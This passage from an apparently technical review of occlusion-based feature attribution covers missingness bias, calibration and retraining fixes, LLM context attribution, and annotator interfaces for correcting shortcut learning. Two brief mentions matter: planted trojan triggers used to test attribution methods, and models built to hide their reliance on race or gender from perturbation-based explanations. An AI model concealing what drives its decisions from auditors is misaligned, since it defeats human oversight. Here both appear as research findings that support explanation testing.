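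Their remedy, layer masking, lets a convolutional network process an image with part of it hidden. The method carries the mask through every layer and discards values that come only from the hidden region. It also fills the border of that region with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the network's edge filters don't respond to a sharp boundary. With this method, a ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly when half of each image's patches were masked.

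Removing the most salient patches first should lower accuracy more than removing random ones, so the order of removal can be used to check a masking method. Black patches gave the opposite result. Average accuracy over all levels of masking was 0.340 for the salient order and 0.181 for the random order, because scattered black squares look more like a maze than one solid block does. With layer masking, the averages were 0.484 for the salient order and 0.577 for the random order, as expected.

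Layer masking also improved LIME explanations. When Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest, accuracy fell to 0.334 if the explanations had been made with layer masking, 0.609 with grey masks and 0.701 with black masks. The layer-masking explanations also overlapped more with the object in the picture, but overlap measures only plausibility, since the explanation for a network that recognises huskies by the snow should overlap with the snow.

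### Correcting the outputs instead of the mask

Retraining a model or rewriting its layers is a lot of work, and impossible if you can only query the model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a much easier fix, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs on masked inputs.

The motivating example is a vision transformer that detects brain tumours in MRI scans. It correctly classifies a full scan as "tumour", but blacking out irrelevant regions changes the output to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Vision transformers can evidently still show the bias when the mask is made of black pixels.

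They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. If P(c) is the share of clean inputs that the model puts in class c, and P′(c) is the share of masked inputs, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_c P'(c)\,\log\frac{P'(c)}{P(c)}$$

Suppose a model calls half of the clean scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but calls only 20% of the masked scans "tumour". The divergence is 0.2 log 0.4 + 0.8 log 1.6, or about 0.19. It would be 0 if the shares stayed the same. The divergence detects a general drift towards "healthy", as intended, but it can miss changes in individual predictions. If masking turned every "tumour" into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumour", the shares would still be equal and the measured bias would be 0.

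The correction, called MCal, takes the model's raw class scores z on a masked input and applies a linear map:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The researchers fit W and b so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the class the model predicted for the clean input. For the four classes in their brain scan data, this means fitting only 20 numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking, because the bias gets worse as the mask covers more.

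They tested MCal on brain scans, chest X-rays, breast tissue images, two sets of medical exam questions and three sets of patient or clinical measurements. It consistently reduced the divergence, and it often beat retraining when it used a separate correction for each level. A single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining. Built-in support for missing data sometimes made the problem worse, as with a tree-based model on two of the sets of measurements.

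Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often "a superficial artifact" of the outputs, which is a reasonable reading of the divergence results. It is much less clear whether the corrected explanations are more faithful. The correction is trained to match the clean prediction, so it learns to undo the effects of masking in general, including those that come from removing evidence the model used.

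In the earlier example, the classifier needs both hospital tags, and hiding tag A lowers the pneumonia probability from 0.9 to 0.2. Suppose masking tends to shift the output towards "healthy", and the correction adds 1.5 to the log-odds of pneumonia to compensate. The output with the tag hidden becomes 0.53, and the tag's score falls from 0.7 to 0.37, although the classifier's reliance on the tag hasn't changed. If the classifier has a single log-odds output and patches are hidden one at a time, a linear correction with a positive slope can change the size and sign of the patches' scores but not their order, so it can't fix a wrong ranking.

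The study measures explanation quality by keeping only the highest-ranked features, hiding the rest, and checking how much of the model's original confidence remains. A correction designed to restore the original answer from a masked input should do well on this measure even if it doesn't improve the ranking.

After the correction, LIME gave less weight to patches at the border of the brain scans, and the researchers point out that relevant features are less likely to be there. This may well be an improvement, but hospitals also put their tags at the border of chest X-rays, so the same change could hide the shortcut that an annotator is looking for. In a small test with the language model GPT-4o-mini, the correction raised the importance of a medically informative word, "hematuria", though Sridhar and colleagues say this needs further faithfulness testing. The obvious test would use a model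 with a planted shortcut, where the right answer is known.

### Retraining on masked data

The older remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like that.

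They turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. They then replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy. If the method found the informative pixels, accuracy should drop sharply. Most of the gradient-based methods they tested did no better than a random ranking, and they did not test occlusion. In a smaller experiment on tiny images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that extremal perturbations, a method that searches for an informative mask, was one of the four methods that identified important pixels.

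Hooker and colleagues admit that the retrained network is not the one being explained. This objection is serious, and their own artificial example illustrates it better than they seem to intend. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative inputs. They take this as a success for ROAR, since the bad ranking now scores poorly.

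But the formula that generates the data adds the same source of noise to all 16 inputs, in different amounts. A linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" inputs to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing the 12 inputs makes the original model worse because it was using them, while a retrained model cancels the noise in another way. ROAR correctly identifies the 12 inputs as containing no information about the label, but it gives the wrong answer about which inputs the original model depended on.

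Finding shortcuts requires knowing which features the original model relies on. If a pneumonia network retrained without the metal token switches to the scanner's text and stays just as accurate, the token will appear unimportant under ROAR, even if the original network depended on it completely.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a mask usually creates an out-of-distribution input, and that the model might have responded differently had it seen such inputs in training. But a model that had seen them would be "a different model, with a different training distribution". They call the usual explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect an importance score to describe what the model learned about the feature, but the score also depends on how the model happens to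 treat a mask.

One of their examples is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, and the training data doesn't determine what the model should output for that. Two such models might both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, while one gives the mask token alone 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The word's score, which is the drop in probability when it is masked, would then be 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, even if the two models agree on every word.

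How much the objection matters depends on what the person wants to do. Someone auditing a classifier that a hospital already uses needs to know about that classifier, and a retrained substitute may no longer rely on the shortcut or may have learned a new one. A team still developing its classifier can train it on masked images from the beginning and deploy that same model, so no substitute is involved.

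### The dispute in 2026

Some of the methods that did worse than random in ROAR have good theoretical support, so there had to be a problem with either the theory or the test. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that the problem was with the test.

ROAR removes features from the highest attribution score down, so features with negative scores stay in the image, and these are often very informative. Suppose a network's logits are 2 for "husky" and 1 for "wolf" when the fur is hidden, and seeing the fur adds 1 to husky and 2 to wolf. The probability of husky then falls from 73% to 50% when the fur appears. The fur gets a negative attribution score for "husky", even though it raised the husky logit and would help distinguish a husky from a car. Because ROAR leaves the fur in place, the retrained network learns from it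 and accuracy stays high, so ROAR rates the explanation poorly even though it correctly reported a negative effect.

Cai and colleagues suggest reversing the procedure by keeping the highest-ranked features, removing the rest and seeing how well a network can learn from what is left. They also retrain only the last layer of the original network, using a tenth of the training data, which is about 100 times faster than retraining from scratch. This partly answers the objection about different models, because the layers that extract features from the image don't change.

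Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features on three small image datasets and reproduced the earlier result that gradient methods do worse than random under ROAR. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank reference image to the real one, did best under the reversed test. They had expected this on theoretical grounds and treat the agreement as support for their test. This is somewhat circular, because a test validated by its agreement with the theory can't also be independent evidence for the theory. Integrated gradients may also have an advantage because the test fills removed pixels with the same reference value that the method uses.

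The method then failed on a large vision transformer, where its ranking was hardly better than random. One possible reason given in the study is that the effects of inputs can cancel along the path from the baseline. For example, with the function (x₁ − x₂)² and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 0 to both inputs at (1, 1). Occlusion would detect both inputs and give each a score of −1, because setting either one to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the study tested only gradient methods, so it doesn't show how occlusion would do on its new test.

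The dispute has clarified what each test measures, but it hasn't produced one that everyone can rely on. Masking without retraining tests the original model on inputs unlike its training data. Full retraining avoids this problem but changes the model. Adjusting only the last layer is a compromise, but it may still let the network use information that it previously ignored.

### Finding a planted trigger

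Another approach is to build a network whose shortcut is known in advance. Casper and colleagues (2023) used an image classifier containing trojans, which are planted triggers that cause a particular wrong answer when they appear in an image. A good attribution map for such an image should highlight the trigger. They tested 16 attribution methods from a standard software library by measuring the average distance between each map and the trigger's true position. For comparison, they scored a simple edge detector and a blank map.

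Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but only occlusion beat the blank map, which it did consistently. This was the form of occlusion that Zeiler and Fergus had introduced a decade earlier.

This is the best direct evidence that occlusion can find a shortcut. It is good evidence because the right answer doesn't come from human intuition or from another round of masking. But the methods that scored worse than a blank map may still have been useful, because average error can favor a blank map over one that shows the trigger. Suppose the trigger covers 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in an image. The blank map misses all 1,000, for an average error of 0.020. A map that highlights the trigger perfectly but has faint noise of 0.03 everywhere else has a higher average error, 0.029, even though a person would find the trigger on it at once.

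Beating the blank map is easy, since highlighting one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would be enough. The conditions also favoured occlusion, because a trojan trigger sits in one place and has a strong effect on its own, so covering it should remove most of that effect. The test shows that masking can expose a compact, powerful cue, despite the biases that Jain and colleagues found. It provides little evidence about diffuse or redundant cues, such as the signs of a hospital that are spread across an X-ray.

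The result also comes from a network that was not built to hide the trigger from an explanation method. Researchers have shown that someone can build a model to hide its use of attributes such as race or gender from perturbation-based explanations.

### Removing passages from a prompt

The experiment seems cleaner with language models, because a prompt with one passage removed is still an ordinary prompt. Masking part of an image can leave a black patch, while removing a passage may leave nothing worse than an abrupt transition. But the information in the passage may also be somewhere masking can't remove it.

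Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe a question about a function in pandas, a software library. The prompt includes documentation that supports the correct answer, but the model already learned the same fact in training. Deleting the documentation changes the output little, so the documentation gets a low score. This is the same problem as with redundant tags, except that the second copy of the information is in the model's weights.

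To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They asked questions with six passages attached, three from those texts and three that the models had not seen. Four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after the fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six passages would score a little over 0.3, so the lowest results are barely better than chance. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores, got 0.34, 0.36 and 0.47 on the three models.

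Trinh and colleagues call this unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should count whether or not the model has already learned its content. But if the score is meant to measure dependence, it ought to fall, because the fine-tuned model depends less on a passage it has learned. The score can't show why it is low, however. When the researchers tried to use the scores to distinguish passages the model had learned from those it hadn't, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An annotator who sees a score near zero therefore can't tell whether the model ignored the information or already had it.

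Passages can also be redundant with each other. On the largest model, before fine-tuning, the passage that AttriBoT ranked first alone recovered 56% of the accuracy that the full context had added, but removing it from the full context lost only 7%. Popular evaluations of these methods would not reveal this problem, because they also delete passages and measure the change, which favors leave-one-out methods.

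### Whether two models rely on the same sentences

Many people use language models whose internals they can't inspect, so it would be convenient to explain them with an open model that gives similar answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For 3,270 yes-or-no questions about a passage, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "yes". They compared these leave-one-out scores between every pair of models.

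The median agreement was 0.451, compared with 0.718 for the models' predictions. Both figures are r², the share of variation in one model's scores that a straight line can predict from the other's. An r² of 0.451 is a correlation of about 0.67, so the models partly agree. Shuffled scores gave an r² of 0.175, and repeating the measurement on the same model gave at least 0.913. The median is a little over a third of the way from the shuffled figure to the repeat figure. With single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168.

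In the pooled data, the models agree on the answer but not on the reasons. But two models that both get most answers right will have similar predictions for that reason alone. Most of the gap between predictions and leave-one-out scores disappeared when the researchers separated the questions by correct answer. The medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for leave-one-out scores when the correct answer was "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 when it was "no".

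Scores for two models can disagree even when both are faithful, because the models may rely on different sentences. When agreement is low, a person who corrects one model on the basis of another's explanation may be correcting the wrong thing. This risk varies a lot from prompt to prompt. When a single sentence strongly supported its answer, Qwen 2.5-14B correctly identified the most influential passage sentence for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts.

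A signal that agrees more across models isn't necessarily better. Attention patterns, which show how strongly a model weights each part of the prompt, agreed closely between open models (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about another model's leave-one-out scores (median of 0.002). Leave-one-out scores agreed less between models, but they measure how the output changes when a sentence is removed. They couldn't be compared for the newer GPT-5 and Claude models, because the providers don't release the probabilities needed to calculate them.

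### Teaching a model what a mask means

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026) extend the argument about masked inputs. They require a faithful explanation to meet two conditions. Its scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model (agreement), and the model's training must have prepared it for that intervention (validity). Covering part of an image with a grey square fails the validity condition for an ordinary image classifier, even if the effect is measured accurately, because the classifier wasn't trained to handle such images.

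Steerling-8B is trained on masked text by design. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a mask token, so its training covers masks in every position and quantity. The importance of a token is its occlusion score, which is the model's raw score for its output with the token present minus the score with the mask in its place. According to its developers, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The method as a whole, which also includes a layer of human-readable concepts, therefore seems to reduce performance only modestly.

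Training a model on masked inputs answers Hase and colleagues' objection for anyone who can train from scratch, because the model that learned about masks is also the one people use. A single token's score automatically agrees with the effect of masking that token, since that effect is what the score measures, but redundancy remains a problem.

Training on masks may make some shortcuts harder to see. A model that learns to restore hidden text can infer one hospital code from another that always accompanies it. Replacement values that match the rest of the input have the same drawback, but after mask training the model fills the gap itself. The mask is valid and the score is accurate, but the annotator will see the shortcut only if someone masks both codes at once.

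## How occlusion results are shown to annotators and how they answer

Occlusion scores are numbers, but annotators usually see them converted into a coloured picture or a list of words. This conversion loses some information that matters for deciding what to correct. Most systems built so far display gradients or the activity of a network's internal components, but their interfaces would work equally well with occlusion scores.

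### Highlighted regions and words

In the radiograph from the first worked example, the hospital tag scored 0.35, the cloudy lung 0.10 and the shoulder −0.02. Heatmap software often divides every score by the largest one in the image, which makes the tag bright red and the lung much paler. An image where the tag scored 0.0035 and the lung 0.0010 would get the same colours, even though covering its tag barely changes the model's output. If the software also ignores the sign, the shoulder looks like weak evidence for pneumonia when it was weak evidence against it. Printing the numbers and using a second colour for negative scores would solve both problems.

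The second colour needs a legend because its meaning can vary. In Jin and colleagues' sentiment displays, red marks positive phrases, even in a review the model classified as negative. In their displays for relations between people, red marks evidence for the class in question.

*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) presents mock-ups that replace the colour gradient with a plain mask and a slider. Moving the slider shows or hides regions according to their importance, and hovering over a region shows the name of the bird part underneath. This makes the picture easier to read, but at any slider setting a region just above the threshold looks the same as one far above it.

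No choice of colours can show interactions that the individual scores miss. If either of two tags is enough on its own for the prediction, both score zero and stay blank. The heatmap also doesn't show what the software put in place of the occluded region. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a classifier still recognised 26.4% of images after the researchers blurred the main subject, a bird, but only 13.3% after they greyed it out. A heatmap made with blurring could therefore make the bird look less important than one made with grey, and an annotator who sees only the colours can't tell which fill was used.

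### Ranked lists

A list puts the most important features first, which is convenient when the same word occurs in thousands of documents. The software usually averages the word's score over all of them, which can hide its effect in individual documents. A word that scores 0.4 in half of its documents and −0.4 in the other half averages zero and drops to the bottom. A misspelling that occurs only twice but scores 0.9 both times goes to the top, although correcting it would hardly affect the model.

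Showing how often a feature occurs helps with the second problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a screen for a classifier that separates AI-written from human-written text. The classifier's features are components of a language model's internal activity. Each has a card with a short description, its contribution to the decision, and the number of times it appeared in the human and AI halves of the training data. Hovering over a card leaves only that feature's words highlighted. The highlights show where the feature is active, but deleting those words might not change the decision by the amount shown on the card.

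### The original beside its masked copy

Showing annotators both versions of the input with both predictions keeps most of the information a heatmap discards, including the size and direction of the change and what replaced the occluded feature. *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes a browser tool in which users select part of a photograph and the software fills it in from the surroundings. The tool shows the top five classes and their scores under each version. When a user replaced the masts of some boats with sky, the classification changed from "dock" to "ocean liner". Removing the ball, glove and base from a picture of a baseball player left the classification correct.

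It's reasonable to conclude that the classifier relied on the masts, although the filled-in sky might also have affected the prediction. The evidence that it ignored the glove is weaker, because the uniform may have been enough without it.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users outline a region and then recolour, move, resize or delete it, and produces a table of the resulting changes. In *Interaction as Explanation* (2024), users paint over everything they think the classifier ignores, then check the class and confidence it assigns to what is left. This is a good way for users to test their expectations, but they can end up covering most of the image, which is when missingness bias is worst.

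A pair of images shows only one mask. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to a graph of masked copies. The method divides an image into 49 patches and searches for small sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. Each set starts a branch, and the images below it show how confidence changes as more patches disappear. For 80% of ImageNet photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. If two separate regions are each sufficient, the graph can show both, so it would reveal the redundant tags, but the annotator has to read a dozen small pictures instead of one.

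### Phrases in a tree

For text, the hierarchical view of Sampling and Occlusion shows how neighbouring words interact. It arranges a sentence as a tree, with single words at the bottom and longer phrases above them, and colours each phrase by its own score. An annotator can see that "interesting" is positive but "not interesting", one level up, is negative. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, "a breath of fresh air" appears as a positive phrase inside a negative review.

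The tree works because a phrase's score doesn't have to equal the sum of its words' scores. But it only includes phrases that the sentence's grammar or a clustering algorithm groups together. Two hospital codes at opposite ends of a report would appear together only near the top, in a phrase that contains most of the text. The colour also doesn't show that the software sampled the surrounding words and replaced the phrase with padding.

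### Forms of answer

The simplest answer an annotator can give is to mark a feature as irrelevant, which sets the target for its importance to zero. Marking a missed feature is harder to translate into a target, because the annotator hasn't said how much more important it should be. A target of 1 would be strange for occlusion scores measured in probability, because hiding any one of the marked words would then have to lower the probability from 1 to 0. A doctor who marks two symptoms as relevant rarely means that the diagnosis should be ruled out if either is missing.

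Pesenti and colleagues show participants an explanation in the form of a box that supposedly marks where a classifier found a face. Participants have six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. They can't resize it, so they can't correct an explanation that covers the face and half the background. When they drag the box, they reject the old location and endorse the new one at the same time. That works for a single face, but a pneumonia classifier may use both the tag and the lung, and a radiologist should be able to reject the tag without denying that the classifier also used the lung. The classifier in this study was fictitious, so nobody retrained a model on the answers.

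Annotators can also judge edited images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to alter an image until the classifier changes its answer. An annotator then decides whether the true class has changed too. One of the paper's datasets contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which the layers of cells around the egg determine whether a follicle is "growing" or "primordial". Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier can do well by judging size. If the generative model shrinks a growing follicle without altering its cells, and the classifier switches to "primordial", the annotator can see that the switch is wrong. The edited image then goes into the training data as a counterexample, with its original label.

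Editing the image with a generator handles cues that a mask can't isolate. Covering part of a follicle doesn't hide its size, and as Bender and colleagues point out, attribution maps can't highlight the absence of a feature. However, the reviewer can only judge the edits that the generator produces. On images of tissue from several hospitals, their preferred generator raised accuracy, averaged over groups with and without the shortcut, from 55.3% to 78.7%. With three older generators, accuracy was 55.3% or lower. In these comparisons, a second network gave the answers instead of a person.

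### One example or every example

A correction can apply to one input or to all of them. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of correcting a single input. Its tool lists a vision model's internal components by their importance to one prediction, and a user can turn a component off and compare the predictions before and after. In one example, someone had written "regular" over a picture of a melanoma, and the model misdiagnosed it. Turning off a component that responds to text restored the correct diagnosis for that picture but left the model itself unchanged. Some of the eight experts who tried the tool warned that such a fix may not carry over to other images.

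When engineers retrain a model on a local correction, it may generalise from it, but how far is hard to predict. A rule such as "ignore this word everywhere" covers far more data per click. It is easy to apply to text, because software can find every occurrence of a word. Applying such a rule to images is harder because the hospital token's position varies between radiographs. The coordinates of a box on one image don't locate the token on another, so somebody has to build a detector for it or find the corresponding concept inside the model.

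Global rules can also be too broad. A radiograph model with several labels might use a chest drain as a shortcut for "collapsed lung", but it should use the drain to predict "medical device present". A rule to ignore drains for all labels would fix the first problem but also remove valid evidence for the second label.

### XMD from the first screen to the updated model

XMD, a debugging tool for text classifiers by Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2023), supports both local and global corrections. The user loads a trained classifier and its training data, and XMD then calculates how important each word was to each prediction. It uses gradient-based attribution, with integrated gradients as the main example, through the Captum software library. It does not use occlusion, although its developers say the framework would work with other explanation methods.

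On the local screen, the upper half shows a training sentence with its true label, and the lower half shows the same sentence with the important words highlighted and the model's prediction. In one example, a sentence calls all Muslims terrorists, and the model correctly labels it as hate speech, partly because of the word "muslims". The user clicks the word and chooses "remove", "add" or "reset". Removed words get a cross and added words get a plus sign.

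This screen shows only sentences that the model classified correctly. The highlights explain the predicted label, while the user is asked about the true one. If the two labels differed, clicking "add" would strengthen the evidence for the wrong label.

The global screen lists words by their average importance across all sentences that contain them. Clicking a word shows those sentences, so the user can check how people use it before deciding. "Remove" applies to every sentence with that word, including those the model got right.

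The clicks become target scores. In the example, "muslims" has an importance of 0.75 and gets a target of 0. An added word would get a target of 1, and every other word keeps its current score as its target. XMD then retrains the model with an explanation penalty, which in one version is the mean squared difference between the importances φ and the targets t over the n words of a sentence:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi(w_i) - t(w_i)\big)^2$$

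The sentence has 12 words and only one differs from its target, so the penalty starts at 0.75²/12, or about 0.05. Because the other words have targets too, the penalty also rises if the model shifts its reliance to them. The user can then download the retrained model.

Lee and colleagues tested the two kinds of correction separately. For local corrections, they used a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews. With the squared penalty, its accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.5% on longer film reviews and from 89.0% to 91.8% on restaurant reviews, but fell from 89.1% to 88.4% on Amazon product reviews. A penalty on absolute differences improved accuracy on all three. In the abstract, they report gains of up to 18%, but the largest gain in the accuracy tables is 12.5 points, on the longer film reviews, or about 15% in relative terms.

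The global corrections were much less convincing. The researchers trained a hate speech classifier to ignore a list of names for social groups, using six versions of the penalty. None of the six improved accuracy on all three outside datasets. The version that helped most on one dataset raised accuracy from 64.5% to 67.9%, but it lowered accuracy on another from 88.2% to 86.3%.

A likely reason is that the rule is partly wrong. Calling all Muslims criminals is hate speech, while calling all burglars criminals isn't, so the name of the group is legitimate evidence. The classifier should stop treating the name as hateful in harmless sentences, but a target of zero everywhere doesn't distinguish those sentences from hateful ones.

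All of these accuracy tests used existing annotations and word lists in place of a user's clicks, so the feedback was probably more consistent than a real person's. Only two graduate students used the screen in the experiments. They annotated 50 sentences at about 60 seconds each, compared with about 110 seconds when they marked the important words from scratch, so XMD seems to make annotation faster.

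### Marking concepts in CBDebug

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) used real people as annotators. Their method, CBDebug, works with models that first score an image for a set of concepts, such as "forest" or "hooked beak", and then combine the scores into a prediction. The annotator reviews the concepts once for the whole task instead of checking images one by one.

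The researchers tested a different display for each of two models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. For PIP-Net, each concept appears as the ten image patches that activate it most, with three full images on request. For Post-hoc CBM, the concepts are a list of words. Six computer science graduate students marked the spurious concepts for both models on two tasks, telling waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs. Two students reviewed each trained model so the researchers could measure how often the two agreed.

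| Task | Agreement with image patches | Agreement with words |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 97.9% | 51.4% |
| Cats or dogs | 82.4% | 44.8% |

Patches may be clearer, since anyone can see that a patch shows bamboo and no bird. But PIP-Net also had 100 to 200 concepts, while Post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30. If two annotators count as agreeing when both keep an obviously fine concept, a long list will produce high agreement almost automatically. The instructions also explained shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow, and warned the students that the word list contained some spurious candidates, a warning that an annotator in a hospital wouldn't get.

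Deleting the marked concepts was not enough, and it lowered the word-based model's accuracy on the worst-performing group of birds (for example, waterbirds photographed on land) from 25.8% to 13.9%. Ordinary retraining brought some shortcuts back through related concepts. After "forest" and "tree" were deleted, "bamboo" entered the top five concepts for landbirds.

CBDebug instead uses the marks to change the training data. It scores every training image for the marked concepts and trains a small classifier to tell the real combinations of scores and labels from randomly shuffled ones. If η is the probability that an image's combination comes from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

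$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A waterbird on land might have an η of 0.8 and so a weight of 4, while a waterbird on water with an η of 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. The method also blends pictures of the marked concepts into images with low weights, without changing the images' labels. For example, it pastes bamboo onto an image of a waterbird at sea.

With the students' marks, accuracy on the worst group of birds rose from 25.8% to 51.9% for the word-based model and from 71.9% to 79.4% for PIP-Net. On cats and dogs, the gain was about five points for each model. The word-based model's result on birds had a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the sessions, so a single session could have turned out much better or worse. But the marks clearly contained useful information, even for the word lists, where the students often disagreed. Enouen and Galhotra note that a mark applies to the whole task,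 so an annotator can't reject a concept for one class and keep it for another.

### Valid features that look wrong

An annotator may also strike out a feature that the model is right to use. Qu, Arguello and Wang (*Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, 2024) trained classifiers on Amazon reviews and looked for influential words that seem to predict the wrong sentiment. "Problems" predicts a positive review, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had none. "Fit" predicts a negative review of a car part, because people mention the fit mainly when the part didn't fit. These are real regularities, and the classifiers performed well on reviews they had not seen. An annotator who removed both words because they looked like errors would probably make the classifier worse.

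The researchers designed three aids for such cases: a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contain the word, examples of those reviews, and typical phrases around the word. In their study of 300 people, combining the chart with examples or phrases worked best. They also found that a language model's guesses about which sentiment a word conveys agreed well with people's guesses. A correction screen could use the model's guesses to detect words whose effect will surprise people, and show examples before it accepts a "remove".

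None of these aids can distinguish a surprising but valid feature from a shortcut. Qu and colleagues focus on features that are predictive, remain so on test data and look odd to people. A hospital tag has all three properties when the test images come from the same hospitals. The pie chart would show that most images with the tag have pneumonia, and the examples would fit that pattern. To tell the two apart, an annotator needs to know why the feature is predictive, or to see whether it is still predictive on data from elsewhere.

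Knowing why a feature predicts an outcome may not be enough to decide whether a model should use it. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. A likely explanation is that doctors gave them more intensive care. If so, asthma is a valid feature for predicting who will die under current treatment, but using it to decide who can safely go home would be dangerous.

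### An illustrative screen for the radiograph

The following screen is an illustration with invented numbers, which extends the earlier radiograph example. The classifier gives the full image a pneumonia probability of 0.90. Beside it, the radiologist sees the masked copies themselves, with these results:

| Hidden region | Replacement | Probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | Grey | 0.55 | 0.35 |
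| Hospital tag | Nearby background | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Empty corner, same size as the tag | Grey | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Cloudy lung | Grey | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Clear lung, same size as the cloudy area | Grey | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Scanner text | Grey | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Hospital tag and scanner text | Grey | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The empty corner and the clear lung are control masks. A grey patch in the empty corner lowers the probability by 0.04, and subtracting this from the tag's drop leaves about 0.31. The result hardly changes with a different replacement, which is further evidence that the drop comes from hiding the tag rather than from adding grey. Covering the cloudy lung lowers the probability by only 0.03 more than covering a clear area of the same size, so the classifier may be making very little use of the disease itself. In practice, one control per region is too few because the effect of a patch varies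 from place to place, and a real screen should give the range over perhaps ten positions.

The last two rows show that the scanner text is partly redundant with the tag. The text seems harmless on its own, but hiding both lowers the probability by 0.60, far more than the two separate drops combined, so the radiologist should mark both.

Below the table, the radiologist can mark each region as relevant, irrelevant in this image, irrelevant in every image, or unclear, and can draw a box around anything the software missed. If they choose "irrelevant in this image", the software can apply an explanation penalty or add counterexamples, as CAIPI does. If they choose "irrelevant in every image", the software first has to find the tag in the other radiographs, and it should show the radiologist a sample of what it found so they can confirm that these are tags.

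If the grey patch in the empty corner had lowered the probability to 0.57, the tag's score of 0.35 would be almost no evidence that the model relies on the tag. The radiologist should then leave the tag unmarked, and the engineers should find a better way to mask parts of the image before asking the radiologist again.

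## Training experiments with planted shortcuts and simulated annotators

After a radiologist marks a hospital tag as irrelevant, engineers still have to make the classifier ignore it. Researchers usually test methods for doing this on a planted shortcut. For example, they add a small grey square to every training image and choose its shade according to the label. In the test images the shade is random, so a model that relies on the square does badly, and the drop in accuracy roughly measures its reliance. A program called a simulated annotator supplies the corrections. Because it has the location of every square, it can mark exactly the right pixels in 60,000 images, which would be too tedious for a person.

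This design tests the last step of the correction loop on its own. In many of the experiments, the program marks every square, whether or not an explanation highlighted it, so unfaithful scores and careless annotators can't affect the result. If accuracy recovers, the experiment shows that correct marks can fix the model, but not that a person would have found the square and marked it correctly. A uniform square is also easier to mark than the hospital-specific traces that Zech and colleagues found throughout their radiographs.

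### How CAIPI turns a mark into training data

CAIPI comes from Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, who named it after the caipirinha because it uses LIME. It builds on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that a person should label. CAIPI starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, and repeats these steps:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled examples.
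2. Choose an example from the pool, usually one the classifier is unsure about.
3. Predict its label, and use LIME to find the k features that influenced the prediction most.
4. Show the person the example, the prediction and the explanation.
5. Turn the person's answer into new training examples and go back to step 1.

LIME's random masks can produce different explanations of the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the features it picked most often.

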